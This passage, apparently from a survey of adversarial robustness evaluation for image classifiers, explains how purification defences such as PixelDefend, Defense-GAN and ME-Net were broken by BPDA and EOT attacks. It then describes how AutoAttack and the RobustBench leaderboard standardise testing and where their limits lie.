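For the ResNet, original accuracy is 92%, natural accuracy 85% and adversarial accuracy 46%. The adversarial figure is the lowest under any single attack. It could have been lower if an image had counted as correct only when the model classified it correctly under every attack.

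The researchers call these attacks white-box because the attacker has the classifier's weights. But the attacks targeted the classifier alone, and PixelDefend purified the images afterwards, so this was a grey-box test. BIM did much more damage than FGSM to the undefended ResNet, but no more than FGSM when PixelDefend was used. BIM's extra steps had presumably fitted the perturbation closely to the classifier, but PixelDefend altered it before the classifier received the image.

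The higher figure in the abstract, 70%, is for a different system, which combines a ResNet trained on FGSM examples with an adaptive PixelDefend. The adaptive version leaves an image unchanged if its probability is above a threshold. Song and colleagues chose the threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks and acknowledge that this version is no longer independent of the attack.

Song and colleagues also tried to attack the purifier and classifier together, by treating the purification process as one very deep network and running BIM through it. The gradients vanished, and after about 10 hours of computation for 100 pictures, the "adversarial" images were identical to the originals. They took this as one of three reasons to think that examples that fool both are hard to find. The other two were that gradient descent had also failed to maximise the PixelCNN's probability, and that the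 PixelCNN and the classifier had been trained separately, so a perturbation that fools one need not fool the other.

Images identical to the originals would have scored 85%, the natural accuracy, but attackers who ignored PixelDefend had already reduced the system's accuracy to 46%. An attacker who knows the purifier can always use the same images as one who doesn't, so the informed attacker's failure was evidence of a weak attack rather than a strong defence. Song and colleagues promised to release their code and invited others to try attacking the system.

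### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven owed at least part of their apparent strength to obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design deprived an attacker of useful gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

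A gradient can become useless in three ways. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds its input. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence uses random numbers. Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow extremely large as they pass through a long chain of computation, such as PixelDefend's.

In each case adversarial examples may still exist close to the original image, but PGD cannot find them. Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms:

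- a one-step attack does more damage than one with many steps;
- a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not;
- a larger budget doesn't help the attacker;
- an attack with no budget at all still fails on some images.

One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network. An attack that got around the encoding reduced its accuracy to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

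### Backward pass differentiable approximation

BPDA gets around shattered gradients. It exploits the fact that a purifier is supposed to return an image close to the one it received, so g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns its input unchanged has a derivative of 1, and BPDA uses this in place of the purifier's own derivative:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\big|_{z = g(x)}$$

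Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the current image x through the real purifier to get z = g(x).
2. Run z through the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z.
3. Change x as if that gradient were its own, and project the result back into the budget as in PGD.

Suppose the input is a single number, which starts at 100 and may move by 8. The purifier rounds it to the nearest multiple of 10, and the classifier gives the wrong label to anything above 103. Near 100 the purifier's output doesn't change at all, so the true gradient is zero and ordinary PGD stays where it is. The classifier's own gradient at 100 is positive, say 0.02, and BPDA therefore moves x upwards by its step size of 2:

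| Step | x | After purification | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | right |
| 1 | 102 | 100 | right |
| 2 | 104 | 100 | right |
| 3 | 106 | 110 | wrong |

An attacker who left out the purifier might stop at 104, which fools the classifier alone, but the purifier would round it back to 100. BPDA therefore keeps the real purifier in the forward pass and replaces it only when computing the gradient. Replacing it in both steps didn't work at all against PixelDefend.

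With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy under PixelDefend to 9% at almost exactly the same budget. They used a wide ResNet with 95% original accuracy and a newer version of PixelCNN for which a trained model was available, so the fall from 46% to 9% is between different systems. They do not give the natural accuracy of this combination, so the 91% error cannot be split into natural and boundary error. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

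BPDA's gradients are only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than PGD. It can also fail if the purifier changes images a lot, since g(x) is then no longer close to x. In that case, the attacker can substitute another smooth function that resembles the purifier more closely.

### Defense-GAN

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) purified images with a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image. Given an input x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², using 200 steps of gradient descent from each of 10 random starting points, and passes G(z) to the classifier. The classifier therefore receives only images that the generator can make.

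On MNIST, the best of their four classifiers had 99.7% accuracy with no attack and 21.7% under a white-box FGSM attack with a budget of 0.3. Defense-GAN raised accuracy under that attack to 98.8%. The researchers describe this as a drop of less than 1% from 99.7%, but the table's "no attack" column is the same for every defence, so it appears to give original accuracy. If so, the drop includes any accuracy lost by purifying unaltered digits as well as the damage from the attack.

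Samangouei and colleagues argued that the search loop itself protects the system, because an attacker has to carry the gradient back through every step. They reported accuracy under attack of 94.7% with 25 steps and 98.8% with 200. However, the same pattern would appear if a longer loop merely spoiled the attacker's gradients, and their black-box results suggest that it did. In those tests, attackers who knew neither the classifier nor the defence trained a substitute network on the labels that the target returned. With the same FGSM attack, budget and purifier settings, they reduced the same classifier's accuracy to between 91.4% and 93.1%, well below the 98.8% under the white-box attack.

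Athalye and colleagues noticed another symptom, which was that an attack with no limit on the perturbation had fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time. They built two attacks, both on MNIST because Defense-GAN had not been shown to work on CIFAR-10. The first searched for adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect purifier would return unchanged. It always found one, at an average ℓ2 distance 1.46 times what the undefended classifier required. The principle behind Defense-GAN therefore gives no protection at that distance.

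The actual program's search, however, ends near the best z and not exactly on it, which moves these adversarial examples enough to spoil them. The second attack used BPDA on the actual program and reduced accuracy only to 55%, with perturbations of up to about 4 in the ordinary ℓ2 norm. A perturbation of size 4, spread evenly, would change every pixel by about 36 levels. The gap between this 55% and the first attack's 0% comes from the purifier's imprecision, so a better search by the defender might lower accuracy towards 0%.

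### Expectation over transformation

Randomised purifiers pose a different problem, because a gradient computed on one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. EOT looks for a perturbation that works on average over the draws. If t is one random version of the defence, the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_t[L(f(t(x)), y)] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_j(x)), y)$$

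At each step the attacker runs the current image through the defence k times, averages the k gradients and moves the image in the direction of the average. Suppose a defence has five equally likely random versions, which give gradients of +0.9, −0.4, +0.6, −0.5 and +0.4 for one colour value. The average is +0.2, so the attacker raises the value. With a step of 2 levels and a budget of 8, the averaged attack uses the full budget in four steps, provided the gradients stay about the same. An attack that uses one random version per step raises the value with probability 3/5 and lowers it with probability 2/5, so after ten steps the value has risen by only 4 levels on average.

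Another of the nine ICLR defences resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, counted only over images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. They dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the label was wrong on all ten runs. They knew how the defence chose its random numbers but not which numbers it would draw.

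If a defence is both randomised and non-differentiable, an attacker can use BPDA on each random draw and average the resulting gradients.

### ME-Net's 82.5%, 40.8% and 15%

Yang, Zhang and colleagues proposed such a defence in *ME-Net* (2019). They are a different group from the one that measured the separation between classes. ME-Net deletes pixels at random and then fills them in by matrix estimation, which treats the image as a grid of numbers and reconstructs it from a few broad patterns. The deletion is meant to destroy the fine structure of an attack, and the reconstruction is meant to preserve the main object. Unlike PixelDefend, ME-Net also retrains the classifier, on ten reconstructed versions of each training picture. Its natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.9%, higher than the 93.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18, which the researchers attribute to the extra variety in the training data.

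Three very different adversarial accuracies for ME-Net are in circulation, all for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Figure | Did the attacker know the preprocessing? | Attack | Version of ME-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82.5% | No | Not traced to an experiment | ResNet-18, natural accuracy 94.9% |
| 40.8% | Yes | BPDA, 1,000 steps | ResNet-18, nuclear-norm reconstruction |
| 15% | Yes | BPDA with EOT over 40 random masks | Singular-value reconstruction |

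The 82.5% comes from Yoon and colleagues' table of attacks that ignore the purifier. The natural accuracy beside it matches that of ME-Net without adversarial training, but 82.5% doesn't appear in any table in the main text of *ME-Net*, where the black-box results run from 87.4% to 93.6%. The 82.5% may belong to one of the other deletion rates that *ME-Net* covers in an appendix.

Yang and colleagues reported the 40.8% figure for ME-Net without adversarial training. They also designed two attacks for ME-Net, which left it with 41.5% and 64.9% accuracy. Both attacks were weaker than plain BPDA, so an attack designed for a particular defence can still test it poorly.

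Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report the 15% in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They noticed that the earlier BPDA attack had used several random restarts but had not averaged the gradient at each step. They tested a version of ME-Net with a faster reconstruction method, which discards the image's small singular values. BPDA alone reduced accuracy to 35%, and averaging the gradient over 40 masks (EOT) reduced it to 15%. EOT therefore accounts for a drop of 20 points, not the 26 found by subtracting 15% from 40.8%. They also listed two more ideas for strengthening the attack, so even 15% may be well above robust accuracy.

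Yang and colleagues also combined ME-Net with adversarial training and reported 52.8% accuracy under BPDA. One of their tables lists this figure beside a natural accuracy of 94.8%, but another lists a natural accuracy of 85.5% for the adversarially trained version, so the first table appears to combine results from two different classifiers. EOT cut the adversarial accuracy of the singular-value version of this combined defence from 50% to 32%, whereas the same architecture reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone.

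A purifier's "robust accuracy" thus can't be interpreted until the reader knows whether the attacker knew the purifier. Published comparisons can also name the wrong classifier. *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* lists a PixelCNN purifier with "ResNet-62" at 82% natural and 61% adversarial accuracy, but *PixelDefend* reports those figures for VGG. Its 62-layer ResNet had 85% and 46%. An earlier paper by Yoon and colleagues has the same row, so the mistake was probably copied with the numbers.

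### The evaluation guidance and thirteen more defences

After these failures, Carlini and colleagues added a checklist to their general advice in 2019. Its items include stating a precise threat model, using adaptive attacks, trying several kinds of attack, describing the attacks, reporting accuracy on unaltered inputs, and plotting the attacks' success against the budget. They warn that the checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation and that following it blindly would probably do harm.

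In a later revision, the entry under "state a precise threat model" in *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) mentions that the defence has no detector, no denoiser and no obfuscated gradients, but it doesn't give the attacker's budget or knowledge.

A threat model can also be too narrow. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey that draws on the same guidance, gives an example with white-box access, an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 and attacks that use gradients or approximations to them. The first two conditions describe an attacker, but the third excludes every other method that attacker could use. Athalye and colleagues would not allow this restriction, because they want a defence to withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones. They also see no sense in limiting the attacker's computation to a few thousand steps.

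By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested against an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences to see whether the results had become reliable, and got around all of them with well-known techniques. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general, but they did not drop any case after seeing the result.

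Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen, blends the input with other images and averages the classifier's outputs. Its underlying CIFAR-10 classifier, which already had some robustness from its training, scored 42.5% under attack. Adding the defence raised accuracy by about 21 points, to 63.4%, against an attacker who ignored the blending, and to about 57% against the designers' adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the full system, including the blending, accuracy was 43.9%, only 1.4 points above that of the underlying classifier.

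The designers' adaptive attack averaged several finished perturbations, each from a weak attack, when it should have averaged the gradients at every step. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious of this attack because on one model it did hardly better than the attack that ignored the defence. They recommend moving results against attackers unaware of the defence to an appendix, as a sanity check.

Purification papers have partly followed this advice. *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* (2023) still gives several tables of grey-box results, but also includes a table of adaptive attacks. Nie and colleagues compared their diffusion purifier with earlier purifiers under BPDA combined with EOT. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) concentrates on PGD with EOT as the hardest case, but uses only 5 draws per step, compared with the 40 used against ME-Net. In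 the same year, Khalili and colleagues still argued for the grey-box setting for devices such as drones. It is unclear how common grey-box results remain in papers from 2025 and 2026.

### What a grey-box figure can support

Defenders reply that some owners do keep their purifier secret. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defences that fail against a white-box attacker might still work against a weaker one, who has to learn about the system by querying it. Even Athalye and colleagues grant that image quilting, one of the defences they broke, may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full details. Image quilting rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean pictures.

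Secrecy helps, however, only if it hides something the attacker needs. Image quilting makes random choices at test time, and its designers had credited much of its strength to attackers not knowing them. EOT attacks succeeded without this knowledge. The black-box attackers of Defense-GAN also knew nothing about the purifier. They needed only the labels that the whole system returned for their queries, and the purifier affects those labels even when it is secret.

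A grey-box figure can support a claim such as "this system labels 46% of pictures correctly when the attacker has the classifier's weights, doesn't know about the purifier and can't query the combined system". If a white-box test on the same system and images gives a higher accuracy, the tester should look for a fault in the attack.

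## AutoAttack and RobustBench as a shared test

Before 2020, research groups that reported CIFAR-10 accuracy "under PGD" at 8/255 often ran quite different tests. Each group chose its own step size, number of steps, number of restarts and loss function, and some attacked only part of the test set. One group ran PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts per image, while the 45.8% for Mądry's network came from 20 steps and presumably a single run. A lower accuracy could therefore result from a weaker defence or from a more thorough test.

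Knowing the number of steps doesn't help much in judging how strong a PGD attack is. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on the Mądry and TRADES networks with seven different step sizes. The loss tended to level off early and always ended below the value their own attack reached.

The usual loss function can also make a defence look stronger than it is. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the predicted label, but it can push the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found vanishing gradients of this kind in a published network with a natural accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack with the usual loss, but 41.16% under an attack with a loss that doesn't depend on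 the scale of the logits.

### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. The first two use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, or 16 levels on CIFAR-10, to explore the whole allowed region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check left the step size unchanged. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far and searches more finely around it.

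The first attack combines APGD with the usual loss. The second uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Let c be the logit of the correct class, w the highest logit of any wrong class, and h₁ and h₃ the highest and third-highest logits overall:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{h_1 - h_3}$$

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2. The DLR loss is then (6 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Logits of 1,000, 600 and 200 also give −0.5, so scaling up a network's outputs doesn't make the gradient vanish. The loss is positive only when the network predicts the wrong class.

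AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, aiming in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for each image, so the attack tries them all. Targeting lowered accuracy substantially for some networks. One trained by adversarial interpolation had 49.40% accuracy under the untargeted form and 37.54% under the targeted one.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes, queries the classifier up to 5,000 times and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so it can still succeed when a defence has made them unreliable.

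The tester supplies only the model, the norm and ε. Croce and Hein kept every other setting the same across datasets, models and norms, so two groups that run the full test on the same network should get nearly the same result.

### Counting the worst case for each image

AutoAttack counts an image as right only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose two attacks on ten images each leave six right:

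| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 6 |
| Attack B | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 6 |
| Both | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 4 |

The average is 60%, but an attacker who runs both attacks finds adversarial examples for six of the ten images, so the adversarial accuracy is 40%. It could have been anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many images both attacks fooled, so a reader can't calculate it from the two separate totals. Averaging also lets a tester raise the score by adding a weak attack, whereas adding an attack can only lower the adversarial accuracy or leave it unchanged.

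One network that Croce and Hein tested against each of the four attacks separately classified 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77% of the pictures correctly. The average is 48.8%, but the network classified only 26.93% of the pictures correctly under every attack.

The attacks run in sequence, each only on the pictures where the earlier ones failed to fool the network, which saves computation. The *RobustBench* software package includes a demonstration with 50 CIFAR-10 pictures and two of the attacks. The network labels 46 of the unaltered pictures correctly. APGD with the usual loss fools it on 19 of those, leaving 27, and APGD with DLR fools it on one more, leaving 26. The adversarial accuracy is 26 out of all 50 pictures, or 52%. Dividing by the 46 pictures that the network originally labelled correctly would give 57%.

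### How far published figures fell

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and for 13 it was more than 10 points lower. For the remaining model, whose designers had used 180 restarts, AutoAttack gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher than theirs.

AutoAttack lowered some models' reported accuracy far more than others'. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the median fall was about 4 points, but nine models fell by more than 10, so readers can't correct old figures by subtracting a fixed amount. The ranking also changed. Adversarial interpolation had the highest reported accuracy of the 25, at 68.7%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%, well below the 44.04% of Mądry's much older network.

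The table's separate results for five CIFAR-10 networks show why a single attack isn't enough. Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled images to adversarial training, and Pang and colleagues changed the training loss. "Jacobian" is a method that regularises the network's gradients, and "k-winners" is one that keeps only the largest activations in each layer.

| Network | Natural | Reported | APGD, usual loss | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
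|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| k-winners | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jacobian | 93.79% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

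APGD with the usual loss fooled Pang's network on only about 4% of pictures, while DLR and FAB fooled it on all of them. FAB did nothing against k-winners, and Square Attack was the most effective there. On Carmon's network, DLR alone came within 0.01 points of the combined result. DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks, since the accuracy a network kept against it was never more than 12 points above the accuracy it kept against the best single attack.

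### RobustBench's rules

In 2020, Croce, Hein and colleagues launched *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Each of its lists has a fixed threat model and assumes a white-box attacker. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an ℓ2 list with a budget of 0.5. A few older ℓ∞ entries, including TRADES, used 0.031 (about 7.9/255), and the RobustBench website marks them with a note.

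RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on submitted figures. A new entry needs a public paper and the trained network's parameters. The maintainers list an entry without parameters only temporarily and label it "unverified". The website shows natural accuracy ("standard accuracy") and adversarial accuracy side by side. If another attack lowers a network's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, a separate column gives the lower figure as the best known accuracy.

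The project's commands use 10,000 test pictures for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet. The choice of pictures can noticeably affect the measured accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Swin-L network had a natural accuracy of 79.7% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 62.3% on a different sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. RobustBench lists the same network at 78.92% and 59.56%. The budget and the attack are the same, so the 2.7-point difference under AutoAttack probably comes from the sample. With 1,000 pictures, a figure near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

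The leaderboard also names the architecture and flags extra training data, since extra data raises both natural and adversarial accuracy. For example, when Gowal and colleagues added CIFAR-10-like pictures to the training data of a WideResNet-70-16, its natural accuracy rose from 85.29% to 91.10% and its adversarial accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. However, the leaderboard counted an early entry trained on additional synthetic pictures as having no extra data, and mentioned the pictures only in a note under the entry's title.

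### Why most purifiers can't enter

RobustBench accepts a defence only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero. A system that rounds its input defeats gradient attacks, and a tester has to design a substitute such as BPDA for each case.
- It is deterministic. Robust accuracy has a different definition for randomised systems, and EOT doesn't always produce a strong attack on them.
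- It runs no optimisation loop when classifying an image. Carrying a gradient back through such a loop is difficult or extremely expensive.

Most of the purifiers described so far fail at least one condition. PixelDefend leaves no usable gradient, Defense-GAN runs an optimisation loop on every image, and ME-Net and diffusion purifiers are randomised. A purifier that passed each image once through a fixed, smooth network could qualify.

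These conditions exclude defences that might work. The maintainers accept this because they consider a reliable test more important than an open one, and they say they will relax the conditions once such systems have a dependable standard test. Croce and Hein had already tried a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients per step. It reduced ME-Net's adversarial accuracy from the reported 40.8% to 18.2%, close to the 15% that Tramèr and colleagues got for a related version. Standard AutoAttack, which doesn't do this averaging, can be much weaker against randomised purifiers.

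A reader therefore can't use the leaderboard to decide between purification and adversarial training. When a purification paper lists its own result beside a leaderboard figure, the two numbers usually come from different tests.

### The leading entries

In the package's model list as of 22 May 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues leads on CIFAR-10. MIMIR, which adds a pre-training stage where the network reconstructs masked images, leads on ImageNet. The other entries below are MeanSparse, which modifies a network's internal features after training; MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one; and the Swin-L network that Reznik and colleagues used.

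| Dataset | Rank | Entry | Architecture | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16, modified | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | MixedNUTS | ResNet-152 and WideResNet-70-16 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| ImageNet | 1 | MIMIR | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | 2 | Swin-L used by Reznik | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |

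The package's list leaves out the extra-data column, so this ranking mixes networks that may have been trained on different data. The project records that information in a separate file for each model.

These defences lead the list, but stronger ones may exist elsewhere. The newest papers in the list date from 2024, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, recorded no change to the code between March and August 2025. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson's network as first on CIFAR-10.

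Errors have fallen substantially since Mądry's network, which has a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10%. Bartoldson's network has a natural error of 6.32% and, under the same attack, a boundary error of at least 19.97%. On ImageNet, the top two entries differ by 0.12 points, or six images out of 5,000, which is too few to tell which network is better.

The ranking uses adversarial accuracy alone, so the top entry isn't the best choice for every user. MixedNUTS classifies 1.51 percentage points more of the unaltered pictures correctly than Bartoldson's network, but 4 points fewer under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, MixedNUTS is the better choice of the two when attacks make up less than about 27% of the inputs, because it makes fewer errors overall.

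Each list includes only one ordinarily trained network as a reference for original accuracy. For CIFAR-10 it is a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78%, and for ImageNet it is a ResNet-50 with 76.52%. Bartoldson's defence has a natural accuracy 1.1 points below the first network. MIMIR's is 2.1 points above the second, but only because it uses Swin-L, a much stronger architecture than ResNet-50. *VanillaBench* instead compares entries with the best ordinary model on record, which has 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The two defences are then 5.8 and 12.4 points lower, but these gaps include differences in architecture and training data.

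Matching the architecture is the fairest comparison, and it gives an average loss of 8.5 points over all 30 ImageNet entries. An exact match may not exist for large WideResNets, so *VanillaBench* compared WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. About half of all its architecture matches are substitutes of this kind.

Defences that share the WideResNet-28-10 of the CIFAR-10 baseline give the clearest comparison. Carmon's entry from 2019 has 94.78% original, 89.69% natural and 59.53% adversarial accuracy. An entry from 2023, trained with pictures from a diffusion model, has 92.44% natural and 67.31% adversarial accuracy. The loss on unaltered pictures fell from 5.1 points to 2.3, while adversarial accuracy rose by nearly 8 points. The additional pictures might also have improved the ordinary network, so the true loss may be larger.

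### Overfitting to a fixed test

A fixed test can lead researchers to unintentionally select defences that resist its four attacks. It can also miss weaknesses that an attack designed for the defence would find. The k-winners network is the clearest example. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, but running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%.

AutoAttack's maintainers added a warning for one symptom of obfuscated gradients, a black-box attack that succeeds where white-box attacks fail. AutoAttack flags a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack, its black-box attack, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the other three attacks have run. A defence that resists all four attacks raises no warning, even if its gradients are obfuscated.

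Attacks from outside the fixed test are the second safeguard. *VanillaBench*, which uses AutoAttack figures, gives MeanSparse 75.28% and calls it the most robust CIFAR-10 model. The package's list puts it second, with 73.10%. For at least some entries, the list shows the best known accuracy instead of AutoAttack's result, so a stronger outside attack would explain the difference. If so, AutoAttack overstated MeanSparse's robust accuracy by about 2 points and put the wrong model first.

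The evidence is more reassuring for ordinary adversarially trained networks. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the best and second-best attacks on record in 2021 differed by only 0.03 points. But many researchers develop new attacks on the Mądry and TRADES networks, so the attacks may also have become too specialised to those networks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces Croce and Hein's manual choice of four attacks with an automatic search for a good combination. This removes one arbitrary choice, but defences can still be tuned to any combination that everyone uses.

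Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence, to which researchers should add their own attacks. Many papers nevertheless report its result as their main one, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. Some papers also run a shortened version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used three of the attacks and a quarter of the test images, and its figures were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's for the same models, which is nearly the gap between the first two CIFAR-10 entries.

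### Blur, occlusion and distortion

The other main objection is that a norm budget covers only small additions to pixel values. Moving a traffic sign sideways by one pixel barely changes its appearance, but along every edge it can change pixel values by far more than 8 levels. The maintainers agree that resistance to small ℓp changes is necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score doesn't guarantee that a model will be safe in use.

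RobustBench's demonstration applies the heaviest of five levels of artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. An ordinary network labels 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks label only 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1% correctly. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, however, adversarial training improves accuracy. The fog is not designed to fool a particular network, so these figures measure neither adversarial nor natural accuracy in the usual sense.

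Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, study changes that an attacker does choose. They test three kinds: blur, a 7 × 7 patch in the centre of a 32 × 32 picture, and a distortion that moves pixels to new positions. An additive purifier has to treat such a change as a large perturbation, and many pictures from other classes may lie within the same distance. NAPPure instead searches for the original picture and the parameters of the change together. If t(x, η) is the picture x after a change with parameters η, and x_adv is the picture received, NAPPure minimises

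$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(x + \sigma n) - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \phi(\eta) + \lambda_2 \lVert x_{\text{adv}} - t(x, \eta) \rVert_2^2$$

In the first term, a diffusion model D removes random noise σn from x, and does so best when x looks like a natural picture. The second term penalises large changes, and the third requires the recovered picture and change together to reproduce what the system received. After 500 optimisation steps, the classifier labels the recovered x.

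The main experiments used 512 pictures from GTSRB, a collection of 43 types of traffic sign, and an additive budget of 24/255. The first row gives the undefended classifier, whose accuracy on unaltered pictures is the original accuracy:

| Defence | Unaltered | Blur | Occlusion | Distortion | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.11% | 57.42% | 13.67% | 1.56% | 3.12% |
| Adversarial training | 88.28–92.57% | 61.72% | 19.92% | 19.72% | 47.85% |
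| Diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues | 89.26% | 61.52% | 46.29% | 21.88% | 60.74% |
| NAPPure, kind of change known | 93.36–94.53% | 86.91% | 74.22% | 51.37% | 83.20% |
| NAPPure, kind of change unknown | 93.75% | 76.17% | 57.23% | 37.37% | 66.40% |

The diffusion purifier protects far less against distortion than against additive changes, which supports the objection to a single norm budget. But NAPPure's best figures depend on an unusual threat model, in which the defender knows the kind of change in advance and picks the version of NAPPure built for it. Against distortion on CIFAR-10, that version reached 48.24% accuracy, while the general version reached only 25.39%, little more than the diffusion purifier's 23.06%. The matching version also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 96.68% to 84.38%.

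In the blur tests, the attacker could vary the blur only slightly around a fixed, heavy one, and so could not leave a picture sharp. Because the allowed changes exclude the zero perturbation, subtracting adversarial from natural accuracy doesn't give a boundary error. Part of the loss may come from the blur itself, whatever the attacker does.

NAPPure also scored 82.81% on CIFAR-10 against additive changes of 8/255, 9 points above Bartoldson's network, but this score can't be ranked with those on RobustBench. Nan and colleagues tested it only with APGD using the usual loss, an attack whose result for Pang's network was off by 89 points. NAPPure is also ineligible for RobustBench because it draws random noise and runs an optimisation loop.

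Reznik and colleagues tested robust networks on pictures that don't start from a photograph. They used a generative model to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet networks labelled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched a person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be close to 50%, because exactly one network of each pair could match any given answer. The results for 17 other RobustBench networks are more informative, because these networks played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A network that is stable within a small perturbation budget therefore doesn't necessarily divide categories where people do.

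RobustBench's maintainers have proposed adding patch attacks, attacks under several norms at once and unfamiliar kinds of change, once a threat model for them is widely accepted. Agreeing on the limits is the difficult part. Nan and colleagues allowed a distortion parameter of up to 1.2 on traffic signs and 3 on CIFAR-10, but another group could reasonably choose other values. Without an agreed limit, distortion results would be as hard to compare as PGD results were before 2020.

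## Adaptive Denoising Purification with all three accuracies

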